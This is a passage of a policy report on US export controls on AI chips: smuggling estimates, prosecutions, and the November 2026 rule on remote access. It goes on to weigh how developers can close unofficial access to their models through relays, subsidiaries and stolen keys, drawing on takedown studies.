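| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
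| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled through 2025 | About 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| C4ADS | Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips worth $1.7 million | None; a count of documented cases |
| C4ADS | Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | None; a count of documented cases |

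Epoch's central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power, excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad. Its range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but some are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. If 150,000 did, and investigators and journalists had found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 600,000. It would be under 190,000 if they had found 80%, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch's central assumption is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

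Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of diverted chips. The estimate could change substantially if either allegation is wrong. The dealer-based method gives a similar estimate (700,000, versus 530,000 from the supply side), but this is only mildly reassuring because the two methods share some cases.

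Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Mismatches like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third port, but this one is very large.

### Prosecutions, blacklists and fines

In the largest case, federal prosecutors announced in March 2026 that they had arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported that the case named neither Supermicro nor its other executives. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. The indictment explicitly traces about $510 million of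 servers to China, though Epoch thinks prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion total got there.

Most cases are far smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covered 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, less than 0.3% of Epoch's central estimate.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly the government can act even when it has a suspect. The American inquiry began in 2024. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list the next month. In October, US senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary about the company. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its export blacklist, on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

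By then Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* treats all of it as bound for China, but C4ADS reports only that Megaspeed imported it. Epoch cites a Bloomberg investigation in which Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 of at least 136,000 processors. Megaspeed says it has complied with the law.

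Politics explains part of the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau. Particular officials are responsible for that failure, but case-by-case enforcement is especially vulnerable to it because someone has to decide to act against a named company with powerful partners.

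The listing is also disputed. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex was included after lending money to a Megaspeed company, but Alibaba says this was wrong because Apex never diverted any chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, doubts that the listing will have much effect, because it omits the usual footnote covering goods made abroad with American technology and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS rejects his reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing adds a presumption that officials will refuse a licence.

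Blacklisted companies can also reappear under other names. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* describes how the leaders of Sugon, a server maker the United States restricted in 2019, formed a company called Nettrix with Sugon's technology and customers. The United States did not list Nettrix until March 2025. An ownership rule might not have caught it sooner, because Nettrix was not a subsidiary but a new company run by the same people.

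Fines work better against companies with assets in the United States. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records a penalty of about $252 million, the legal maximum, against Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company. The software company Cadence paid $95 million. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips, and a smuggler's shell company may have no assets to pay a fine. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably earned $140 million from three reported cases, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

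None of this establishes whether prosecutions reduce smuggling. Epoch's estimate of smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, before the Supermicro arrests in March 2026. Epoch thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow, but nobody has yet published a 2026 estimate that could test this.

### Tighter rules and more smuggling

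Part of the rise in 2025 probably came from a letter that April requiring Nvidia to get a licence for its H20, a weaker chip designed for legal sale in China. Although the letter went only to Nvidia, it cut off the supply of H20s to every Chinese buyer. Epoch estimates that China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s since the chip's introduction in 2024. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China between April and July 2025, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

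That is nearly 15,000 a month, about the same rate as the lawful H20 imports. The comparison is rough, because the ban did not cause all of the smuggling. It had begun well before April, and many buyers wanted the newer Blackwell chips, which had never been legal. But the smugglers could evidently supply computing power on the scale that the government had just cut off.

The controls as a whole may still have held China back. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. American companies were also building data centres rapidly, which would have reduced China's share even without controls.

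### The clarification on overseas subsidiaries

A rule can also lose its force without anyone repealing it. Since November 2023, US law has required a licence to export advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. (The same applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.) In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the new system's requirements.

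Exporters then had reason to ask whether the older requirement had also ended. Quartz (2026) reported concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Blackwell chips without licences. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which was dated May 31 and had reached companies by June, stated that the requirement had applied all along.

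BIS closed the gap for new shipments but let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance did not define that term. For about a year, a rule formally in force had left room for the practice it prohibited. Its text had hardly changed, but suppliers doubted that anyone would enforce it.

### Renting computing power abroad

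Renting was a simpler way to use the same chips. A Chinese company could not buy the best Nvidia processors without a licence, but it could pay a data centre in Malaysia or Japan to run its work on them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) stressed that these deals were neither secret nor illegal. In one deal, a Japanese cloud company agreed to give Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips for $1.2 billion. Other customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years.

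ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The estimate is uncertain because data centres don't publish their customer lists. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the capacity commercially available to rent, so the true amount must be well below it. ChinaTalk's own figure is about 1 million. The two-fifths share can't be added to Epoch's figure of a third for smuggled chips, because Epoch's total leaves out rentals.

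### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on November 16, 2026 that took effect three days later. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, while McGuire puts it at about 800. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would exceed the limit at least twentyfold.

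Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. That is well over the limit, even though it is only a fifth of the centre's capacity, so a supplier who knows of the arrangement needs a licence to send the centre more chips. Dividing the work between two sites that operate as one doesn't avoid this requirement, because the limit applies to "linked data centres" together. Renting the chips to a Singapore firm that trains models for the Chinese company doesn't avoid it either. If the data centre won't say who owns its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

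The rule also affects chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts using its chips for the restricted purpose, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. Centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS did not define "significant".

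BIS also now reads its older rule more broadly, saying that it always required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. McGuire thinks the government could use this reading against Megaspeed. But a company has a fair complaint if it relied on BIS's published advice that renting out computing power was not an export.

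A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. McGuire welcomes the licence requirement but expects smugglers to move to other countries, such as Nepal or Bhutan. The data-centre limit does not apply to systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

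WilmerHale doubts that existing law allows all of this. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has still not passed, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS partly avoids the problem by attaching its conditions to the chips, which are plainly exports, rather than regulating computing services directly. A court might accept that for new shipments but reject it for a foreign company that changes customers years after its chips arrived.

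### Rentals inside the United States

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as a control on operators of data centres outside the country. McGuire calls this a huge loophole and predicts that Chinese companies will move their work from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. He says Commerce already has the power to stop them.

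Moving the computing power to Virginia defeats the rule if its purpose is to limit how much Chinese companies can use. If the purpose is to keep control, the move is an improvement, because American officials can demand an American company's records and cut off a customer far more easily than they can in Malaysia. So far that advantage is mostly potential, because the government has never completed the rule that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

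In Rhodium Group's model, if the United States channels Chinese demand to American cloud companies, it has seven times China's computing power in 2027 and either five or three times by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make itself. If it instead enforces strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales, it has 12 times China's computing power in 2027. By 2030 that rises to 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to five times if production grows quickly. In the long run, China's own chip production might therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

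### Early signs

The most direct sign of an effect so far is a forecast. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November 2026, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia computing entirely. This suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. But the rule still allows Moonshot to rent below the limit, rent inside the United States or use a data centre that obtains a licence.

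At the start of December the rule had been in force for about two weeks. Existing suppliers had more than two months left to apply for licences, and officials were to judge each application separately, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. If officials kept approving applications, much of the trade would continue. Even if Moonshot lost its chips in February, a delay in its releases would not show for months and might have several causes. Developers were also acting against distillation, and in January 2026 the government had begun to consider selling H200 chips to China case by case.

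The rule may not last either. Commerce suspended its affiliates rule within weeks as part of the trade truce with China, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a notice extending the suspension beyond November 2026.

### What carries over to model access

The best parallel is between a data centre renting chips openly to Tencent and OpenAI selling openly to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. Both suppliers know their customers and would probably obey a new rule. The history of chip controls also suggests that some customers would then turn to relays, as some Chinese chip buyers apparently turned to smugglers in 2025.

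The experience with Nettrix applies even more strongly to model access, because a relay can replace a banned account within hours, while setting up a new server company takes work. But a late ban does more good than a late arrest, because it cuts off the account's access to the model, while a smuggler's customer keeps the chips. The exception is a ban on a distiller, who keeps the answers already collected.

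The limit of 12 million units would be a poor model for a rule on hosted access. It can work for training because a company needs thousands of chips working together to train a large model. If the company divides them among several data centres, it has to link the centres, and the limit then applies to all of them combined. A distiller, however, can send its requests through thousands of unconnected accounts, and answering them takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

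The legal basis for chip controls doesn't easily extend to models either. BIS can attach conditions to a chip in Malaysia because someone exported it. For a model that runs on American servers, the government would again face the unsettled question of whether hosted access is an export. The November rule also removed the Biden-era control on model weights, which lawyers had disagreed about whether to treat as still in force.

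The chip rule might directly restrict access to models in one situation. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the limit covers a foreign data centre's non-Chinese customer if that customer is "providing SI models to" a Chinese company ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). If OpenAI served Alibaba's subsidiary from a data centre in Singapore using more than the permitted computing power, the data centre's suppliers might need a licence. OpenAI could probably avoid this by serving the subsidiary from American servers.

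Unofficial use of models should be easier to measure than chip smuggling. Researchers estimate smuggling from indictments, dealers' advertisements and mismatched trade records, and their estimates differ by a factor of five or more. A model's host records every request it answers. It may not know who sent a request through a relay, but it can count the requests from each account before and after a change in the rules. No customs office can do the same for chips that have already crossed the border.

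## Choosing a method and checking whether it worked

The first question is whether a law or contract already forbids the route, because the answer can rule out one of the methods. The choice then depends on how many people supply the route, how fast others replace them, and whether any authority can reach them. It also depends on how many harmless users would lose access and how quickly someone has to act.

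### Whether a rule already forbids the practice

Case-by-case enforcement requires that someone has broken a rule. OpenAI can stop selling to one Chinese-owned company in Singapore, but the next one has just as much right to buy, and cutting off the first won't deter others because that company did nothing wrong. OpenAI could end the practice only by adopting a rule against selling to all such companies.

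A relay operator is in the opposite position. Developers' terms already prohibit any resale of API keys, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so another prohibition matters only if it raises his expected loss. Suppose he thinks he has a 1% chance each year of losing $50,000 to the authorities, an expected loss of $500. A new law that doubled the penalty would add $500, while police who used the old law to raise his chance of being caught to 10% would add $4,500. A new law can still help if it makes him easier to catch, for example by requiring hosting companies to check their customers.

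### Numbers, replacement and reach

Bans and prosecutions work best against a few actors who are hard to replace. Relays are a poor fit, since DT Next passes on a report of tens of thousands of resellers in China. The speed of replacement may matter even more than the number:

share of time out of action = replacement time ÷ (replacement time + time before the next ban)

An operator who is banned after 30 days and needs one day to return is out of action about 3% of the time. That share rises to a third if the developer bans him after two days instead, or if the ban still comes after 30 days but he needs 15 days to return.

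Developers can slow the replacement of closed routes by making accounts harder to open, and police can help by pursuing suppliers that many operators share. The GitHub page of the most common relay program in Team Cymru's scan listed 26 commercial sponsors, according to Help Net Security. Fifteen sold model access through relays, seven sold connections through household internet addresses, and two sold accounts. The nine suppliers of connections and accounts are probably better targets than the fifteen relay sellers, unless the suppliers are just as easy to replace.

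The people who pass identity checks for resellers may be harder to replace. A broker told Cheng that his Claude orders went mostly to people abroad who had already verified accounts for cryptocurrency exchanges. But this network also shows how durable such suppliers can be, because it took on Claude accounts as a new product.

Most relay operators live in China, where the authorities mostly leave them alone. When nobody can reach the offenders, the remaining options are to act against the lawful businesses that serve them or to change the product.

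### Harmless users and urgency

A general rule also shuts out harmless users, so it is easier to justify when much of the traffic is harmful or when nobody can tell harmful use from harmless use. If the harm comes from one way of using the model, it is often better for the developer to redesign the product so that the harmful use stops working and ordinary use continues. Anthropic did this when it protected Claude's reasoning, and it reported that distillers harvested 90 to 99% less data.

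Redesign is useful against people the developer can't identify, but it fails when harmful and harmless users want the same thing. For example, a developer can't redesign a model to help with engines for delivery vans but not for army trucks.

A developer can also reduce demand for an unofficial route by offering a lawful alternative. Zhang and colleagues note that prices set for companies can be too high for students and individual researchers. A cheap academic plan would draw some of them away from relays, though it couldn't help those in China under current region rules.

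A developer can ban an account in minutes, while a bill such as the Remote Access Security Act can wait most of a year in the Senate. If harm is already happening, the developer should ban the accounts it knows about and use the time to prepare a more lasting measure. Switching off a model for everyone, as the June 2026 order in effect did, makes sense only when the danger outweighs all the good the model would do while it is off.

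Leaving a route open is reasonable if closing it would do more damage than the use does, or would push customers from a route the developer can monitor to one it can't. Whoever makes this decision should record current use and specify in advance what evidence would change the decision, such as signs that one customer is collecting answers in bulk.

| Question | Relays | Subsidiaries in permitted countries | Stolen keys |
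|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rule already forbid it? | Yes, the developers' terms and often the law | Anthropic's terms do; US law, OpenAI and Google generally do not | Yes, the criminal law |
| How many actors? | Reportedly tens of thousands | Unknown, but the largest parents are few and well known | Unknown; a few services pool many stolen keys |
| How fast does a replacement appear? | Within hours | Slowly, if it needs contracts and a bank account | As soon as a thief finds another key |
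| Who is within reach? | Some hosts, suppliers and shell companies | The American developer that sells the access | The key's owner and the host; seldom the thief |
| How much harmless use would suffer? | A lot | A lot, mostly ordinary business use | Very little |
| How urgent is it? | Urgent for a distillation campaign, otherwise not | Seldom urgent | Very urgent, because losses can reach $100,000 a day |
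| Method | Redesign, with bans and cases against shared suppliers | A rule backed by ownership checks, or leave it open and monitor | Case enforcement, with spending limits on every key |

The entry for subsidiaries offers a choice because developers disagree about the harm. A developer that fears a Chinese parent will benefit from any use of the model needs a rule against selling to its subsidiaries, while one that fears only distillation may prefer OpenAI's approach of selling openly and monitoring. A rule also needs continued enforcement, since Ant and ByteDance reportedly kept using Claude after Anthropic adopted one.

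### How long takedowns disrupt a market

Nobody has published a controlled study of a crackdown on relays, but researchers have studied several takedowns of other online markets where customers also badly want the service and sellers can return under a new name.

The most thorough of these studies is about "booters", websites that rent out attacks which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. Police seized the domains of 48 booters in December 2022, about half of those operating, and of 11 in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good data. The police redirected the seized domains to a page that the researchers ran, so the researchers could count the customers who kept coming. They also had four sets of attack records, two of them from decoy servers that booters tried to use in attacks. For each set, they used earlier trends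 and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect, then compared this with the number recorded.

Of the 48 booters seized first, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 came back after the second seizure. The sites that returned after the first seizure drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had, but the number of attacks fell by only 20 to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. The second seizure had no clear effect on attacks. The 20 to 40% may be an overestimate, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

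The market recovered partly because new small booters opened and because the two largest, which launched more than half of all attacks by the booters' own figures, survived both seizures. Some effects may have lasted longer than six weeks. Twenty-three operators never returned, and people on a popular hacking forum became less likely to think that booters were legal.

An earlier seizure shows how much the choice of measure matters. The FBI took 15 booter sites in December 2018, and *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the effect using traffic records from two internet providers and a major exchange point. Booters bounce their attacks off other people's servers to make them bigger. Traffic to those servers fell at once, but there was no significant change in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of attacks.

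Customers of illegal marketplaces move even faster. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, followed 133 million Bitcoin transactions through 24 unexpected closures, some by police and others by operators who ran off with the money. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, and in half the cases within three. Five days after a closure, 85% of the regular users the researchers expected to see were trading on another market. The users who moved had typically traded about ten times as much as those who didn't. If relay customers behave the same way, closing a relay will mostly stop casual users, and heavy users will move to another relay.

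The closest parallel to an AI developer's bans comes from Twitter in the early 2010s. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought accounts from 27 merchants and learned to recognise how each merchant registered them. Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts those merchants had created. The researchers immediately bought 14,067 more, and 90% were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, and only 54% were suspended.

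Twitter could do this because it controlled the product being sold, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Relays can be disrupted more deeply than booters, because a relay that loses its accounts is useless until its operator gets new ones, while a booter can move to a new address and keep its means of attack. To make the disruption last, Thomas and colleagues recommend making accounts more expensive to register and catching fraudulent ones at sign-up.

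### Resale price and account lifetime

If enforcement makes a route harder to supply, the resale price should rise. In October 2026, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* (안, 2026) put the price of American models in China at 10% of the official rate. Qian had found much the same in May, before OpenAI greatly increased its bans over the summer. The two prices don't come from a repeated survey of the same sellers, so there could have been a modest rise, but a large one is unlikely.

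Even a careful price survey can mislead, because a price doesn't show what the customer gets. Merchants selling Twitter accounts did not noticeably raise their prices after the mass suspension, although nine in ten of their accounts no longer worked. A customer who got no replacements would have paid about ten times as much for each working account. Claude accounts carry a similar risk. Cheng reports that one seller of identity checks warned that Anthropic might ban an account as soon as it passed the check, and that the buyer would get no refund. An AI researcher paid 1,250 yuan (about $190) for an account and never got in. To be useful, a survey therefore has to include buying the access, testing it, and dividing the price by the amount of genuine use it gives.

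A developer can easily calculate the average lifetime of the accounts it has banned, from first use to ban, but this average leaves out the accounts it never found. If it bans 90 relay accounts after one day each and misses ten others that work all year, the average is one day, even though customers can still use the other ten. Buying accounts from resellers and timing how long they last avoids this problem, but Cheng could find no such data for the rented Claude accounts.

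Relay lifetimes can also mislead because an operator who changes servers looks like one relay closing and another opening. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes a similar case from espionage. Security firms had twice exposed LapDogs, a network of hacked routers and rented servers that hides where Chinese hackers' attacks come from. It was running on new servers within a month of the old ones going offline. Two researchers found it by searching for a file name that its operators had used before. Anyone who tracks relays should record the operators' habits as well as the relays' internet addresses.

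### Traffic, wrongful refusals and displacement

Traffic volume comes closest to measuring use, provided the researcher counts it at the right place. Visits to the seized booters stayed low long after the attacks had recovered. Connections to known relays might likewise fall only because customers had switched to relays the researcher doesn't know about. The developer's count of answers sent to suspected relay accounts is better, but it depends on which accounts the developer recognises as relays. If detection improves during a crackdown, measured traffic can rise while actual traffic falls. The developer can avoid this by keeping its old records and applying the new detection method to both periods.

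Developers often use appeals to estimate wrongful refusals, the cases where a measure shuts out an honest user, but these estimates can be too high or too low. Owners of only 0.08% of the accounts that Twitter suspended asked to have them restored, and 93% of those requests were for fraudulent accounts. Thomas and colleagues concluded that more than 99.99% of the suspensions were correct, but this assumes that every honest user appealed. Some probably gave up. A developer can get a better figure by picking banned accounts at random and examining them by hand, as the researchers did before the mass suspension. The developer would also have to count people who failed an identity check, since they may never have had an account to ban.

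Displacement is the hardest to measure because no single developer can see where its former customers go. Liu Xiaopai, who runs an AI image company, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts to bans and used to buy a replacement each time. He has since added three accounts for Google's Gemini, and if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead. But he also became interested in Gemini because it found the cause of a fault that Claude had missed, so if he switches, the bans will be only part of the reason. Whether the switch counts as a success depends on who is judging. Anthropic would have one fewer customer in a closed region, but an American official who wanted to keep all frontier models out of China would have gained nothing.

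All five measures need a baseline and enough time. Booter attacks recovered within about six weeks, so anyone judging the first seizure after a month would have called it a success. Three months is a better minimum. A developer can also apply a new check to a random half of new accounts and compare the two halves. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because resellers will move to accounts that escape the check, which they can't do once it covers everyone.

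### An example in which bans triple

Suppose relays try to keep 5,000 accounts working, each giving customers $100 worth of usage a day at official prices. The developer bans an account after 15 days on average, and the operator takes six hours to replace it. The developer then improves its detection and bans accounts after five days. The accounts cost so little that operators keep their prices the same. When customers lose access to a relay, they make up half the lost usage through other routes. In the last column, the developer also makes sign-up stricter, so replacing an account takes five days.

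| | Before | Faster bans | Faster bans, slower replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime of an account | 15 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Time to replace it | 6 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Bans per month | 9,800 | 28,600 | 15,000 |
| Accounts working at any time | 4,920 | 4,760 | 2,500 |
| Usage through relays per day | $492,000 | $476,000 | $250,000 |
| Usage moved to other routes | $0 | $8,000 | $121,000 |
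| Total unofficial usage per day | $492,000 | $484,000 | $371,000 |

If the developer only bans accounts faster, accounts last a third as long and the number of bans almost triples, but total unofficial usage falls by less than 2%. If banned accounts also take longer to replace, usage falls by about a quarter, although the developer bans far fewer accounts than with faster bans alone. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of access, and a fall in that number can be a good sign.

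The result depends heavily on accounts being cheap. If each account cost the operator $230, as in the earlier break-even calculation, banning them after five days instead of 15 would raise his cost from 15 to 46 cents per dollar of usage. Many customers who came for the discount would leave. A developer should find out what accounts cost resellers before it decides whether faster bans are worth the effort.

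### Whether the market will outlast enforcement

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, doubts that any of this will achieve much. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that distillation campaigns are an offshoot of a large market with many kinds of paying customers. The market supplies the accounts and, as a by-product, stores requests and answers that laboratories can train on. He thinks the market is so lucrative that sellers will adjust to any restriction short of a ban on everyone.

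The takedown studies support Uren's view that the market will survive, but what it sells can still become less useful to distillers. Three months after he wrote, Anthropic's protection of Claude's reasoning made the stored records less useful to them without closing any relays. This only partly answers Uren, because distillers can still learn from final answers. But it suggests that developers should judge their defences by what distillers can collect, since the number of relays may hardly change.

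Uren sees more promise in penalties for particular companies. Anthropic pointed out to legislators that Alibaba has American investors and operations, which gives the US government some leverage over it. But Uren doubts the government will use it. Reuters reported in June that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were about to go on the Entity List, and the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

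He was largely right about distillation, which has led to no such listing. But in November the Commerce Department listed an Alibaba subsidiary in a chip-smuggling case, so the trade relationship doesn't prevent every action against a large Chinese company. Governments should still expect their use of penalties to depend on the state of trade talks, so developers can't rely on penalties as their main defence.

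### Lists of names and countries

The Atlantic Council makes a different objection, that lists go out of date. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a set of common export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. But some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The Council mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that companies systematically took advantage of this by setting up wherever the rules were weakest. It concludes that rules for AI will also fall behind if they name only certain companies and countries.

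This is a good argument against relying on the Entity List alone. It is weaker against an ownership rule, which covers a new subsidiary from its first day without anyone adding its name to a list. The comparison with spyware also leaves out an advantage that AI developers have. A spyware company that moves abroad takes its product with it, whereas a Chinese company that opens an office in another country still has to buy Claude from Anthropic or one of a few cloud companies, and those sellers can apply the same rule everywhere.

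The Council also proposes that governments track people, because founders and staff of spyware companies often reappear at new ones. Tracking them could catch companies like the server maker Nettrix, which an ownership check would probably miss. The Council sensibly limits this to officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries, since extending it to every former employee would punish engineers for where they once worked.

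Its last two proposals are to screen American investment in foreign companies that build offensive AI and to enlist allies. Allies would help most with evidence, since a supplier in California may need records from Singapore's company register or an Indonesian police inquiry to learn who is behind an account.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

The most serious reason to doubt that closure is worth the trouble is that anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The gap may be closing. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in December. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*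 (2026) reports that Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write software, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi costs about half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra.

For ordinary programming, the objection is largely right. Keeping Claude from a student in Shanghai prevents very little if the student can use Kimi. Small differences can still matter to professionals. Liu found that one OpenAI model couldn't solve about five of his problems a week, while the Claude model he used at the time usually failed on one. That explains why he wants Claude, but it doesn't give a government grounds to stop him.

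The objection is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a few months can be enough to fix the flaws that a new model finds. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a longer gap than Raschka's overall figure. But defenders benefit only if they use that time, and if a route stays open for the first four months of a six-month gap, they have only two months left.

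If open models catch up in six months, a statute that takes ten months to pass can't protect the model that prompted it, though it may protect later ones. Only a measure that is ready at launch, such as vetted access or a product designed to reveal less, can protect a model for the whole time before open models catch up.

Distillation may be part of the reason open-weight models are so close behind frontier models, which further complicates the objection. If so, stopping distillation would lengthen the gap, though nobody knows by how much, and the short gap would be a reason for closure.
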